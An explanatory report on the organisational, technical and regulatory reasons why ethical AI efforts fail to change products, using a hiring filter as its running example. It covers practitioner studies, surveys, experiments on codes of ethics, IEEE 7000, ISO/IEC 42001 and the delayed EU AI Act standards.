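# Why efforts to develop ethical AI and autonomous systems may fail: organisational, technical and cultural obstacles

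## What ethical AI projects set out to do, and how far they have got

Ethical AI projects try to make artificial intelligence fair, safe, transparent and accountable to the people it affects. Companies, research laboratories and public bodies run them, and industry usually calls the work responsible AI. The work also covers autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that act for a time without a person directing each step, such as driverless cars, robots and AI agents. A project may only publish a page of principles, or it may include a test that a system must pass before release or a team with the authority to stop it. Many of these projects have made little difference to the systems people use, and some that did make a difference did not last.

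IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) is an early and ambitious statement of what ethical projects in artificial intelligence and autonomous systems (AI/AS) aim to do. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional body with over 400,000 members that also writes technical standards. More than a hundred people from universities, companies and governments contributed to the draft, which IEEE released for public comment on 13 December 2016. The contributors wanted every "technologist", a term that covered the people who market a system as well as those who design it, to have the education, training and power to put ethical considerations first. They also wanted ethics to be part of engineering, rather than left for a lawyer or philosopher to consider afterwards.

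IEEE's draft was openly provisional, so its advice took the form of "candidate recommendations". Alan Winfield, a robotics professor who co-chaired its committee on general principles, described it in a 2016 Robohub article, also titled *Ethically Aligned Design*, as a request for input in the tradition of the documents that defined the Internet. IEEE did intend the advice to lead to practice, and had already approved three standards projects: P7000, on a process for handling ethical concerns during design; P7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems; and P7002, on data privacy.

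One committee reported in the IEEE draft that leaders gave engineers little or no direction on which human values a system should respect. It found that engineers had neither the habit nor the power to raise ethical concerns, and that while they felt responsible for safety, they tended to refer larger social questions to other departments. It also found that developers documented their systems poorly and that no independent body existed to check whether a product met ethical criteria. The committee suggested a senior "chief values officer", review boards with members from several disciplines, and a certification scheme, but warned companies not to delegate ethical responsibility to the officer. Researchers have reported most of the same obstacles in the ten years since, so it is hard to blame later failures on a lack of warning. IEEE's contributors also expected that designing for users'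 values would give a company a competitive edge.

### From a principle to a system in use

A completed project goes through six steps. A hiring filter is a simple example. Suppose a company gets 1,000 applications for similar jobs and wants a program to pick 200 for its recruiters to read.

1. The company adopts a principle: its AI will treat people fairly. Hardly anyone could object to this, and no engineer could build anything from it.
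2. Lawmakers or a standards body spell out what the principle demands of this type of system. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field from a Stanford University institute, has an example that fits: an employer has a person review every rejection by its screening tool, tells candidates about the tool, explains the main factors and offers a way to ask for reconsideration.
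3. The team turns fairness into a measurable requirement. It might decide that the share of qualified applicants whom the filter wrongly rejects may differ by at most two percentage points between men and women. Say 100 qualified men and 50 qualified women apply, and the filter rejects ten of each. The counts match, but the rates are 10% and 20%, so the filter fails. The team also has to settle who is qualified. Nobody can observe that when the application comes in, so the team uses a proxy, a measurable quantity in place of the thing it cares about. Managers' ratings of people whom the company hired earlier would be a typical choice.
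4. Engineers design to the requirement. They may look for better data, remove inputs that give away an applicant's sex, and use a fairness toolkit, which is software that computes error rates for each group. They write down what they did.
5. Someone decides on release. A ten-point gap against a two-point limit ought to mean delay, provided that the team fixed the limit before it saw the results and that the person deciding has the power to hold up a launch. Stanford HAI gives examples of both safeguards: a team that defines failure thresholds before launch, and a company that documents who can approve a release.
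6. People supervise the filter in use. Recruiters check its rejections, someone answers complaints, and engineers repeat the test when the jobs or the applicants change.

Different people usually do each step. Executives write the principle, committees write the standard, data scientists choose the measure, and a product manager with a launch date may well decide on release. The recruiters who supervise the filter may never have met any of them. So the meaning of "fair" has to stay the same through several handovers, and careful work at one step does not make up for a lapse at a later one.

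### Three kinds of failure

A company can publish a principle, appoint a committee and complete a checklist without changing how its software ranks applicants. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) use the term "symbolic compliance" for committees, documents and reviews that satisfy a regulator without altering what the organisation does. They take the idea from legal scholarship, particularly Edelman's work on how personnel departments responded to anti-discrimination law. An organisation can comply symbolically without acting in bad faith. Critics speak of ethics washing when a company publicises its commitments to gain reputation or avoid regulation but changes nothing it builds.

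In other cases the effort changes the product but still misses the ethical aim. A team brings a hiring filter's error rates for men and women to within two points of each other, but it used managers' ratings to define "qualified", and those managers had underrated women for years. The filter passes its test and is certified, but it still rejects good applicants.

A project can also work at first and fail later. The filter might treat applicants well for a year, until a new head of department drops the human review to save money, or the engineers retrain the model and skip the test because nobody asks for it any more.

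The distinction matters partly because each kind of failure needs different evidence. To find out whether an effort changed the product, researchers have to compare the product with and without it. They can detect a missed aim only by looking at what happens to applicants, and a reversal only by checking again later. Most research on responsible AI instead consists of people in companies describing their own work.

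### What practitioners report

The review by Deng and colleagues brings most of that research together. Its nine authors, five of them at Microsoft Research, gathered 161 peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to August 2025. They began with 45 papers they already knew, added the results of database searches, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They included only studies that collected evidence from industry practitioners, meaning people who build, test, manage or review AI systems for a living. They excluded papers that only tested a tool or dealt solely with public agencies.

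Researchers relied mostly on interviews, using them in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. They used surveys in 28 studies and workshops in 26. Only three studies involved contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work, and only two ran a controlled experiment. Most participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom, although the review gives inconsistent figures. According to one passage, Americans took part in 130 of the 161 studies, but another puts the American share at 38% and the British share at 14%. Only nine studies had participants from Asia.

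Within those limits, Deng and colleagues find that practitioners have become more aware of ethical issues. In studies published between 2019 and 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their jobs, and some believed that their work raised no such issues. Practitioners in more recent studies mostly recognise the issues, including those with no formal role in the area. The best evidence is probably a study by Vaast, who interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and the same 26 again in 2023; they described a general shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Most other comparisons are between different groups of people studied some years apart. For instance, the share of practitioners who considered fairness important was larger in Oldfield and colleagues' 2024 study than in Holstein and colleagues' 2019 study, but the two teams sampled differently.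 Law seems to have helped. European practitioners are consistently more aware than others, and they often attribute this to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

Responsible AI work, which depended on volunteers in the early studies, has also become a job. Developers in those studies came across bias by chance or raised it in informal conversations, and some companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities". Since 2023 researchers have met responsible-AI engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Some teams now have standing procedures for fairness testing and tend to start this work earlier, while they are still deciding what problem a model should solve. At some companies, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets.

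The third change is that many practitioners now use free fairness toolkits, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn or IBM's AIF360, and adapt them to their own products. Few knew of these toolkits before 2022. However, more than 100 of the 161 studies describe the available tools and guidelines as too abstract for the work at hand, and more than 120 report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development.

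Accounts like these are good evidence of what people in companies know and do, but much weaker evidence of what happens to applicants. An engineer can truthfully report running a fairness test before every release without knowing whether the people the filter rejected deserved to be rejected. The collection includes only two experiments, so there is also little evidence that a given toolkit or checklist caused any improvement. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than colleagues who decline, which would make awareness look higher than it is.

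Another limit is that most of the studies concern systems that predict or classify, as the hiring filter does, and few deal with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Deng and colleagues consider it unclear whether the findings apply to it. They call for research inside laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where the pace and the stakes may produce different problems.

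### What companies report

For numbers on companies as a whole, the main recent source is a survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey. Between the 2024 and 2025 rounds, the share of respondents whose organisation had no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. The average score for maturity rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-point scale, on which level 2 means that a firm is still integrating its practices and level 3 that it has all the necessary ones in place. Respondents also named the main obstacles to putting responsible AI into effect:

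| Obstacle | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in knowledge and training | 51% | 59% |
| Limited resources or budget | 45% | 48% |
| Regulatory uncertainty | 40% | 41% |
| Technical limitations | 32% | 38% |
| Organisational resistance | 22% | 26% |
| Lack of executive support | 16% | 14% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop of thirteen points, but a change in which firms took part could account for some of it. The newer round covered about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Its respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. The earlier round was larger, with more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, according to McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*. Neither year's figures include China.

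The order of the obstacles may depend on the respondents' jobs. For someone who runs a company's AI governance, it is more awkward to say that executives do not support the work, as only 14% did, than to say that staff need more training. Viganò, Hauser and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, found a different order in a much smaller group in Switzerland. They interviewed nine professionals in responsible-AI jobs and two academic advisers, then held a workshop with 13 people. Money came up most often as an obstacle, because companies had no dedicated budget or underestimated the time involved. One interviewee mentioned a less visible cost, the profit a firm gives up when an ethical check makes a project unviable, and added that a manager who badly wanted the project might look for ways around the check. Eleven interviews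 are too few to settle the ranking, but they make it risky to treat the 59% as proof that ignorance is the main problem.

A company could have a responsible AI policy and still have any of the three failures, even if its respondent answered every survey question honestly. The 11% comes from a question about the effects of such policies, which included "have not implemented" as a possible answer. On the same question, 20% of respondents reported no significant effect, up from 18%, while 25% reported fewer incidents, up from 17%. Most of the other effects listed were business outcomes, such as revenue, brand reputation and time to market.

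Although policies spread, the share of organisations actively working to reduce risks to equity and fairness fell from 29% to 22%, and the share that considered those risks relevant fell from 34% to 30%. The share working to reduce inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71%. Companies seem to have given the extra attention to errors that hurt them directly, which would mean less attention than before to people such as job applicants screened by AI.

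There is little evidence from outside the companies. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database, a collection of documented cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Its editors depend heavily on English-language media and on cases that attract attention, and companies put far more AI into use over the same period, so it is unclear from the increase whether the average system became more or less likely to do harm.

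## Why ethical principles do not settle design decisions

A company's fairness principle is of little help to an engineer deciding whether a hiring filter should take account of gaps in an applicant's employment history. The engineer can defend counting the gaps because the filter then applies the same criteria to everyone, or defend ignoring them because the filter then doesn't penalise people for time spent raising children. Both are reasonable uses of "fair", so the choice has to be made on other grounds, perhaps the launch date or what the team did last time. Likewise, "respect privacy" could mean collecting less data, guarding it more closely, or letting applicants decide what happens to it.

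Many people in industry seem to define ethical AI narrowly. *Operationalising AI ethics* (Morley, Kinsey and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 54 practitioners and interviewed six. Of the respondents, 91% considered it very important to design AI ethically. Asked which principles their companies claimed to follow, they most often named privacy and security (41%) and least often autonomy and solidarity (7%). Companies have to spend money on data protection anyway, which may be why it came first. The interviewees repeatedly defined ethical AI as "AI that isn't biased", and they found the number of competing frameworks confusing. The survey circulated through social media and mailing lists, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

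### What 84 guidelines had in common

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 published guidelines, searching until April 2019, to find out how far they agree. Companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. Twenty came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, while no African or South American country had produced its own. The collection includes two later editions of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*.

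Jobin and colleagues sorted the contents into eleven principles. None of the eleven appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half:

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | What different documents took it to require |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Publishing source code; telling people that AI is in use; explaining decisions in plain language |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Preventing bias; a right to appeal; a more diverse workforce; sharing the benefits of AI |
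| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Security against hacking; preventing discrimination; preventing bodily injury |
| Responsibility | 60 | Settling legal liability in advance; acting with integrity; whistleblowing |
| Privacy | 47 | Collecting less data; controlling who has access; new laws or certificates |

Sustainability (14 documents), dignity (13) and solidarity (6) came last.

The third column matters more to an engineer than the second. A team could publish its source code, give a rejected applicant no explanation, and still cite some of the 84 documents to claim it had been transparent. The preferred remedy also seems to depend on who was writing. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly proposed audits, whereas companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Companies also mentioned discrimination less often than fairness or bias. The documents variously named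 developers, designers, institutions and the whole industry as responsible for a system.

Some of the agreement also comes from the method of counting. Jobin and colleagues grouped terms as different as "accessibility", "diversity" and "redress" under justice and fairness, so a promise of accessible software and a promise of compensation could both add to the 68. They clearly acknowledged the divergence. A larger review for the Council of Europe (2020) covered 116 documents, again found no principle common to all of them, and reported sharp disagreement over what to do in practice. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) reviewed 200 guidelines and recommendations.

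### When fairness and privacy conflict

Jobin and colleagues noticed that AI ethics guidelines ask for larger and more diverse datasets to remove bias, and also ask companies to give people more control over their data. These demands can conflict when a team tests a hiring filter for racial bias, because the team needs data on applicants' race, which applicants may not want to share.

Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 applicants are qualified, 120 of them white and 30 Black. The filter wrongly rejects 12 of the white applicants (10%) and 9 of the Black applicants (30%). However, the company's privacy rule allows it to collect only what recruiters need in order to judge an application, and they do not need to know anyone's race. Without that information, the team sees only 21 wrong rejections among the 150 qualified applicants, or 14%. It cannot distinguish this filter from one that wrongly rejects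 17 white and 4 Black applicants, roughly 14% of each group.

Each compromise has a drawback. The team could make the question about race voluntary and store the answers away from the applications. If half the applicants answer, it will have about 15 qualified Black applicants to study, and one rejection more or less will move their error rate by nearly seven percentage points, so the team could not check a two-point limit. Even with answers from all 30, one rejection moves the rate by more than three points, so the team would have to pool several rounds of hiring and hold sensitive data for longer. It could instead guess race from names and addresses, but some guesses would be wrong, and the company would then hold a racial label for applicants who never supplied one. The team could also drop the test and trust the filter without checking it.

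A company can promise both fairness and privacy without specifying how much of one to give up for the other. Legislators in a given country may have settled that question, but then the answer comes from the law rather than the company's principles. Even fairness alone can require a choice, because some mathematical definitions of it cannot all hold at once.

In *AI Ethics*, Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022) surveyed 99 practitioners and lawmakers in 20 countries and rated "conflict in practice" a highly severe challenge to applying ethical principles.

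Well-meaning people can resolve such conflicts in opposite ways. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, a University of Bath study, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking. One worked on a chatbot for people who may be victims. Because an abuser might be watching the screen, the chatbot has no user accounts, stores no internet addresses and resets after two hours without activity. Another participant, who gathered intelligence on the dark web, considered strict data protection "kind of a hindrance to the cause" and combined personal data from many sources to find victims. The first participant took privacy to mean leaving no trace of a person, while the second took it to mean keeping the collected data secure.

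### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Doctors also work with vague principles, but theirs have had more influence. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, observes that AI guidelines had converged on principles close to the four classic ones of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Mittelstadt argues that these principles work in medicine, though imperfectly, because four conditions support them, and that AI development lacks all four.

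Doctors and patients share the aim of making the patient well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. An AI developer has no equivalent of the patient, since the applicants whom a hiring filter screens are not the customer and the company's main duty is to its shareholders. That was as true in 2026 as in 2019, but the Bath interviews suggest that a common aim is not enough. Do-Ngoc and Carmel chose a field in which everyone wants to stop exploitation, and still found deep disagreement about how to treat personal data. Perhaps the duty to a particular person matters more than the aim. The chatbot's designers were thinking of whoever was typing, while the investigator was thinking of cases to uncover. Freedom from shareholders does not seem to be enough either. *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (Cools, 2025) draws on 22 interviews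 about the BBC, a public broadcaster, and reports a gap there between the principles of transparency and explainability and actual practice.

Second, medicine has a professional history in which doctors have learned from failures. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, covered professional conduct and a paternalistic duty to benefit patients. Respect for patients' choices came later. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the experiments of Nazi doctors, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Software engineers have codes too, but Mittelstadt considers them short, theoretical and lacking in specific guidance. Companies have since hired specialists in responsible AI, but people still come to the field from professions with different habits of thought. When Do-Ngoc and Carmel asked a participant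 involved in trafficking investigations whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, the participant replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". Another participant, who had worked both in universities and with the police, worried about biased training data and about how border agencies would use the results.

Medicine also has tested methods for getting from a principle to a decision. Ethics committees, professional societies and licensing boards turn principles into hospital policies and precedents, so a doctor with a difficult case rarely has to reason from "do no harm". In 2019 AI developers could use methods such as value-sensitive design, which brings the values of affected people into the design process. However, researchers had tried these methods mainly in universities, and had no reliable way to tell how far a finished product reflected a given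 value. Mittelstadt adds that people can agree on a principle without agreeing on the requirements they derive from it. Even if everyone accepts fairness, the team has to justify the two-point limit separately.

Developers now have far more methods, but little proof that they work. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, calls knowledge of how to enact responsible AI "immature and emerging", which fits practitioners' complaints about abstract tools. Many software developers now use coding agents, which are AI programs that write and change software, and some have begun to put ethical rules in the instruction files that guide these agents. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examined 40,079 such files from the code-sharing site GitHub and found ethics-related statements in 39.4% of them. These statements are concrete rules, which the guidelines of 2019 lacked, but they mainly concern developers,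 maintainers and other members of the software project. The people who use the software, whom public guidelines aim to protect, get much less attention.

The last of Mittelstadt's four differences between medicine and AI development is accountability. A patient can sue for malpractice, and a medical board can take away a doctor's licence. IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, can at most expel a member, who can then carry on working. Mittelstadt proposed licensing developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police.

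Accountability for AI is probably where most has changed since 2019. The European Union's AI Act, a general law passed in 2024, places duties on the organisations that supply and use AI systems, but does not create a licence that an engineer could lose. Inside companies, accountability is often still vague. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, few of the companies that publish AI principles define who must build them into daily work. Such a company could be fined for a discriminatory filter without knowing which employee should have stopped it.

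### Whether reading a code changes decisions

Mittelstadt doubted that codes of ethics have much effect by themselves, partly because of an experiment on software developers. The ACM describes its code as a basis for ethical decision-making. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

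Each participant imagined being the new lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the backbone was the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short written scenarios. Most came from dilemmas programmers had posted on an online forum, and two resembled well-known scandals. For each scenario, participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

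The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' responses to any of the 11 vignettes. In one scenario, a developer could either copy company data to a personal drive to work on it at home, or stay late at the office. Among professionals, 84% of those who saw the code (41 of 49) and 84% of those who did not (47 of 56) would have stayed late. Excluding the two students who had neither opened the page with the code nor spent time on the instructions made no difference.

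The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. On a question about collecting user data, 31% of professionals with the code and 39% without it chose the first of the two actions. The students differed in the same direction, 28% against 44%, although one or two such gaps could easily arise by chance across 11 vignettes. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compares a specific code with a general statement of good intentions. Participants reported what they would do, with no manager, deadline or colleague involved.

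So the result is good evidence against expecting much from a single reading of a code, but it does not cover codes that managers discuss, teach and enforce for years. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

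McNamara and colleagues found some evidence that knowing about a notorious scandal may influence developers more than a code of ethics does. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran software that detected official tests and cut pollution only during them. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would have built such software, and the other students were significantly more willing to. The researchers suggest reminding developers of notorious cases. However, they had not randomly assigned students to know about Volkswagen, and students who follow such news may already have been more careful.

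A later experiment measured what engineers built instead of what they said they would do. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine learning engineers to each write a program that predicts people's mathematics scores from biographical details in a job application. About four-fifths of the engineers were taking a university training course and the rest were freelancers. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group received training data that left out some kinds of people, as real data often do, and another received data without this flaw. The other two groups received the flawed data with either only a reminder that algorithms can be biased, or the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for the missing people.

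The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing random scatter. It did little about bias, meaning errors that consistently go the same way for a group. Engineers who understood the advice in the paper reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Better data helped most, and about a third of that benefit came from engineers working harder when they had good data.

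Clearer principles could achieve only so much, because the advice was about as specific as a principle can become and still failed with most of the people who received it. These people were doing a graded assignment or a short freelance job, though, whereas a company could check whether its staff had applied a correction. Four years later, *Behavior Matters* (Dong, Patil et al., 2024) still described attempts to change data scientists' behaviour as a new area of research.

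### Whether rules should be the goal

Defenders of general principles accept that a principle cannot settle a design decision, but value it for other reasons. People with different interests can start by agreeing that a filter should be fair before they argue about the two-point limit. A principle can also change a profession's norms. "Respect patients' autonomy" does not settle many medical cases, but it helped to replace the older attitude that the doctor knows best. An engineer who wants to delay a launch is in a stronger position when the company has publicly promised fairness than when the objection looks like a personal scruple. The ACM experiment does not count against this argument, because norms take years to form and participants saw the code only once, but there is little direct evidence for it in AI either.

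Other critics object to how researchers frame the problem. People who speak of a "principles-to-practice gap" tend to assume that the principles are finished and that engineers need tools or rules to apply them. *The Gaps that Never Were* (Ruster and Davis, 2025) found that this did not fit the three startups it studied, where staff revised their principles as they worked and their values shifted with circumstances. *The Narrowing of Values*, by a University of Helsinki research group, argues that any project narrows a principle when people act on it, and so proposes asking whether outsiders who complain can get the narrowing reversed. It also questions why anyone should start from principles instead of starting from the problem and working out which principles are relevant.

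Herzog and Blank (2024), in *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, criticise the demand for clearly actionable rules and the habit of outsourcing guidance to ethics experts, because they think both tend to turn ethics into another technical specification. They want engineers, people with direct knowledge of the subject and others to reflect together on what a principle means in each case, with support from permanent institutions. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes three pilot studies of a similar approach, in which groups work through a moral question together and participants speak as more than "users" or "designers".

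Reflection, however, sets no definite standard for developers to meet. A rejected applicant can challenge a filter that broke a two-point limit, but can hardly challenge a discussion. A company that wanted to change nothing could also hold discussions indefinitely. The evidence for reflection is thin too. It comes from three startups, three pilots and a small number of interviews, and none of it compares the resulting products with those of teams that followed fixed rules. For military AI, Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI ethics principles to practices*, propose combining the two approaches by having an independent board, with members from several interested groups, interpret the principles and derive specific criteria from them. Developers would then have a definite standard, though its success would depend on the board's independence.

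Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four ways in which ethical concerns get lost. A person may not notice a concern, may notice it but give it less weight than something else, may lack the money or authority to act on it, or may act and see the result narrowed or abandoned. More ethics training might help people notice concerns, but it would not give them the money or authority to act. One researcher they interviewed concluded that a tool to assess the risk of forced labour needed long contact with the people it would affect, but the fellowship that funded the work provided neither the resources nor the mandate for this. Do-Ngoc and Carmel still see a role for written procedures. They want teams to record the reasons for their choices, including what data they decided not to collect. In the hiring example, that record would show that someone chose not to ask about race, and that the company therefore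 never found out whether its filter was biased.

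## Why standards and rules leave gaps

A company that wants firmer guidance than its own principles can adopt a published standard, a set of requirements that an outsider can check. The kind of standard determines how much the check reveals. A product standard sets a result the product must achieve. Under EN 1078, the European standard for bicycle helmets, a laboratory drops a helmet with a dummy head inside onto an anvil, and the helmet fails if the head decelerates at more than 250 times the acceleration due to gravity. A process standard sets out the steps a team must take when designing something. A management standard covers how an organisation assigns responsibility, deals with risks and corrects its mistakes.

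A product standard for hiring filters could limit the gap between men's and women's error rates to two percentage points, and a tester could then fail a filter with a ten-point gap. The best-known AI standards contain no such limits. They cover processes and management, so a company can follow them closely and still sell that filter.

### IEEE 7000 and the design process

IEEE 7000-2021 is the finished form of P7000, IEEE's project on ethical concerns in design. It consists of five processes, which a team building the hiring filter would carry out roughly as follows:

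1. Exploring the context. The team describes how the filter will work and whom it will affect, including applicants, who will never operate it.
2. Finding and ranking values. The team asks these people or their representatives what good and harm the filter could do, how it could affect people's character, and which duties it could breach. The questions come from three traditions in moral philosophy: utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics. The team then ranks the values that emerge, with the involvement of management.
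3. Defining requirements. The team turns the important values into requirements for the system. Fairness might lead to the two-point limit.
4. Designing around risks. The team looks for ways in which the filter could miss its requirements and adds safeguards, such as human review of rejections.
5. Managing transparency. Throughout the project, the team records its reasoning and decides what to tell applicants, customers and others.

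A project that conforms keeps a record that lets an outsider trace each value to the features that serve it. This partly meets Do-Ngoc and Carmel's call for teams to record their reasons. However, the team decides what the record contains. One team could settle on a two-point limit and another on a ten-point limit, and both could conform if they had consulted people, ranked the values and documented the result. IEEE also states in the standard's scope that it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy.

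### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, a company first decides whether its AI management system will cover the whole organisation or a defined part of it. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The company then sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its risks against them, and compares its safeguards with a list of 38 in an annex. It may leave out any listed safeguard if it records a justification. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. It then monitors the management system, audits itself, reports the results to management and corrects what went wrong.

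A company can hire an independent certification body to check all this. The auditors read documents, interview staff and sample records. If they're satisfied, they issue a certificate, usually for three years, and return each year for a shorter check.

Suppose the vendor of the hiring filter measures a ten-point gap and enters it in the risk register, and an authorised manager accepts it. The auditors can confirm that the vendor followed its procedure, and the vendor can keep its certificate. The auditors are not required to rerun the fairness test or decide whether ten points is too much. The certificate may not even cover the filter, if the vendor limited its management system to another product. An employer buying the filter would have to check the certificate's scope and ask separately for the test results.

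The certificate is still useful evidence about the organisation. It suggests that someone is responsible for the filter and that the vendor has a way of dealing with complaints. The yearly visits might also reveal that a new manager has quietly dropped human review, if the vendor had listed that review among its safeguards.

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, is looser still. NIST released it in January 2023 as voluntary guidance, and it offers no certificate. It groups the work under four headings: govern (policies and responsibilities), map (the context and possible harms), measure, and manage. NIST deliberately lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate.

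Both documents reach many companies. In the 2025 survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 36% of organisations said ISO/IEC 42001 influenced their decisions on responsible AI, and 33% named the NIST framework. The GDPR came first with 60%, followed by the AI Act with 43%. The results have no separate figure for IEEE 7000, and only 4% of organisations chose "other". The survey did not offer ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework as answers in 2024, so the results don't show whether their influence has grown. "Influence" can also mean little, since a company could be among the 36% because its lawyers had read the standard, even if it had never applied for a certificate.

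### European standards for the AI Act

The AI Act classes most hiring software as high-risk. The provider, meaning the company that develops it, must manage the software's risks, examine the training data for bias, keep logs, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act does not specify how much bias is too much or what level of accuracy is appropriate.

Harmonised standards should supply that detail. The European Commission requests them from CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, whose joint committee on AI is called JTC 21. After they publish a standard, the Commission reviews its substance, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If the standard reflects the law accurately, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the Act's requirements,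 but only those the standard covers, according to the Commission's 2025 request. Providers may comply another way, but they must then show that their method is good enough.

This arrangement depends on the standards arriving before the duties do. They did not, as these dates show. Most come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026:

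| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| June 2025 | With the first deadline missed, the Commission sets a new one of August 2025, which CEN and CENELEC also miss |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures and aim for the last quarter of 2026 |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the duties for high-risk systems |
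| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard takes legal effect |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

JTC 21 probably had too little time from the start. It received its request more than a year before the law was final. It could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, under which a company sets its own criteria for risk, because the Act protects the health, safety and rights of other people. Committees of this kind also work by consensus among national delegations, and most of their experts have other jobs. In October 2024, six months before the first deadline, the Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, was still describing in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* what it expected of the standards. *European AI Standards* (Kilian,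 Jäck and Ebel, 2025) examined how 23 European organisations that develop AI were coping a month before the deadline, when they still had only draft standards to prepare for.

Under the emergency measures of October 2025, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 was to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). CEN and CENELEC also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

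It is hard to develop standards both quickly and openly, and the process had already been criticised for being closed. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, had questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, called on the Commission to improve transparency. The committee's membership matters because a private committee that decides how much bias is too much is making something close to a political decision.

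### What exists in late 2026

EN 18286 is the only harmonised standard in force. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission listed it. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of providers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the standard "changes everything" and describes it as a framework for governance, life-cycle control, documentation and consistency.

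EN 18286 doesn't change much for the hiring filter, because it is another management standard. Companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 can use a mapping between their existing system and the Act's obligations, according to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), the British edition. A vendor can now gain a legal presumption that it runs its organisation properly, but not yet one for how it tests the filter for bias, because the other standards were still in development in late October. Providers of hiring software also assess themselves, because among the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately from regulated products, only biometric systems can need an outside assessment.

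Standards for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are further behind. The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested these standards by October 2026. The Commission points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not bring a presumption of conformity.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU responded to the missing standards by postponing its deadlines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the duties for hiring software by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by a year. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for hiring software would have begun. The legislators' main reasons were that the standards, the guidance and the national authorities that should supervise companies were all late. They argued that keeping the original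 date would have raised costs and led to different interpretations in different countries.

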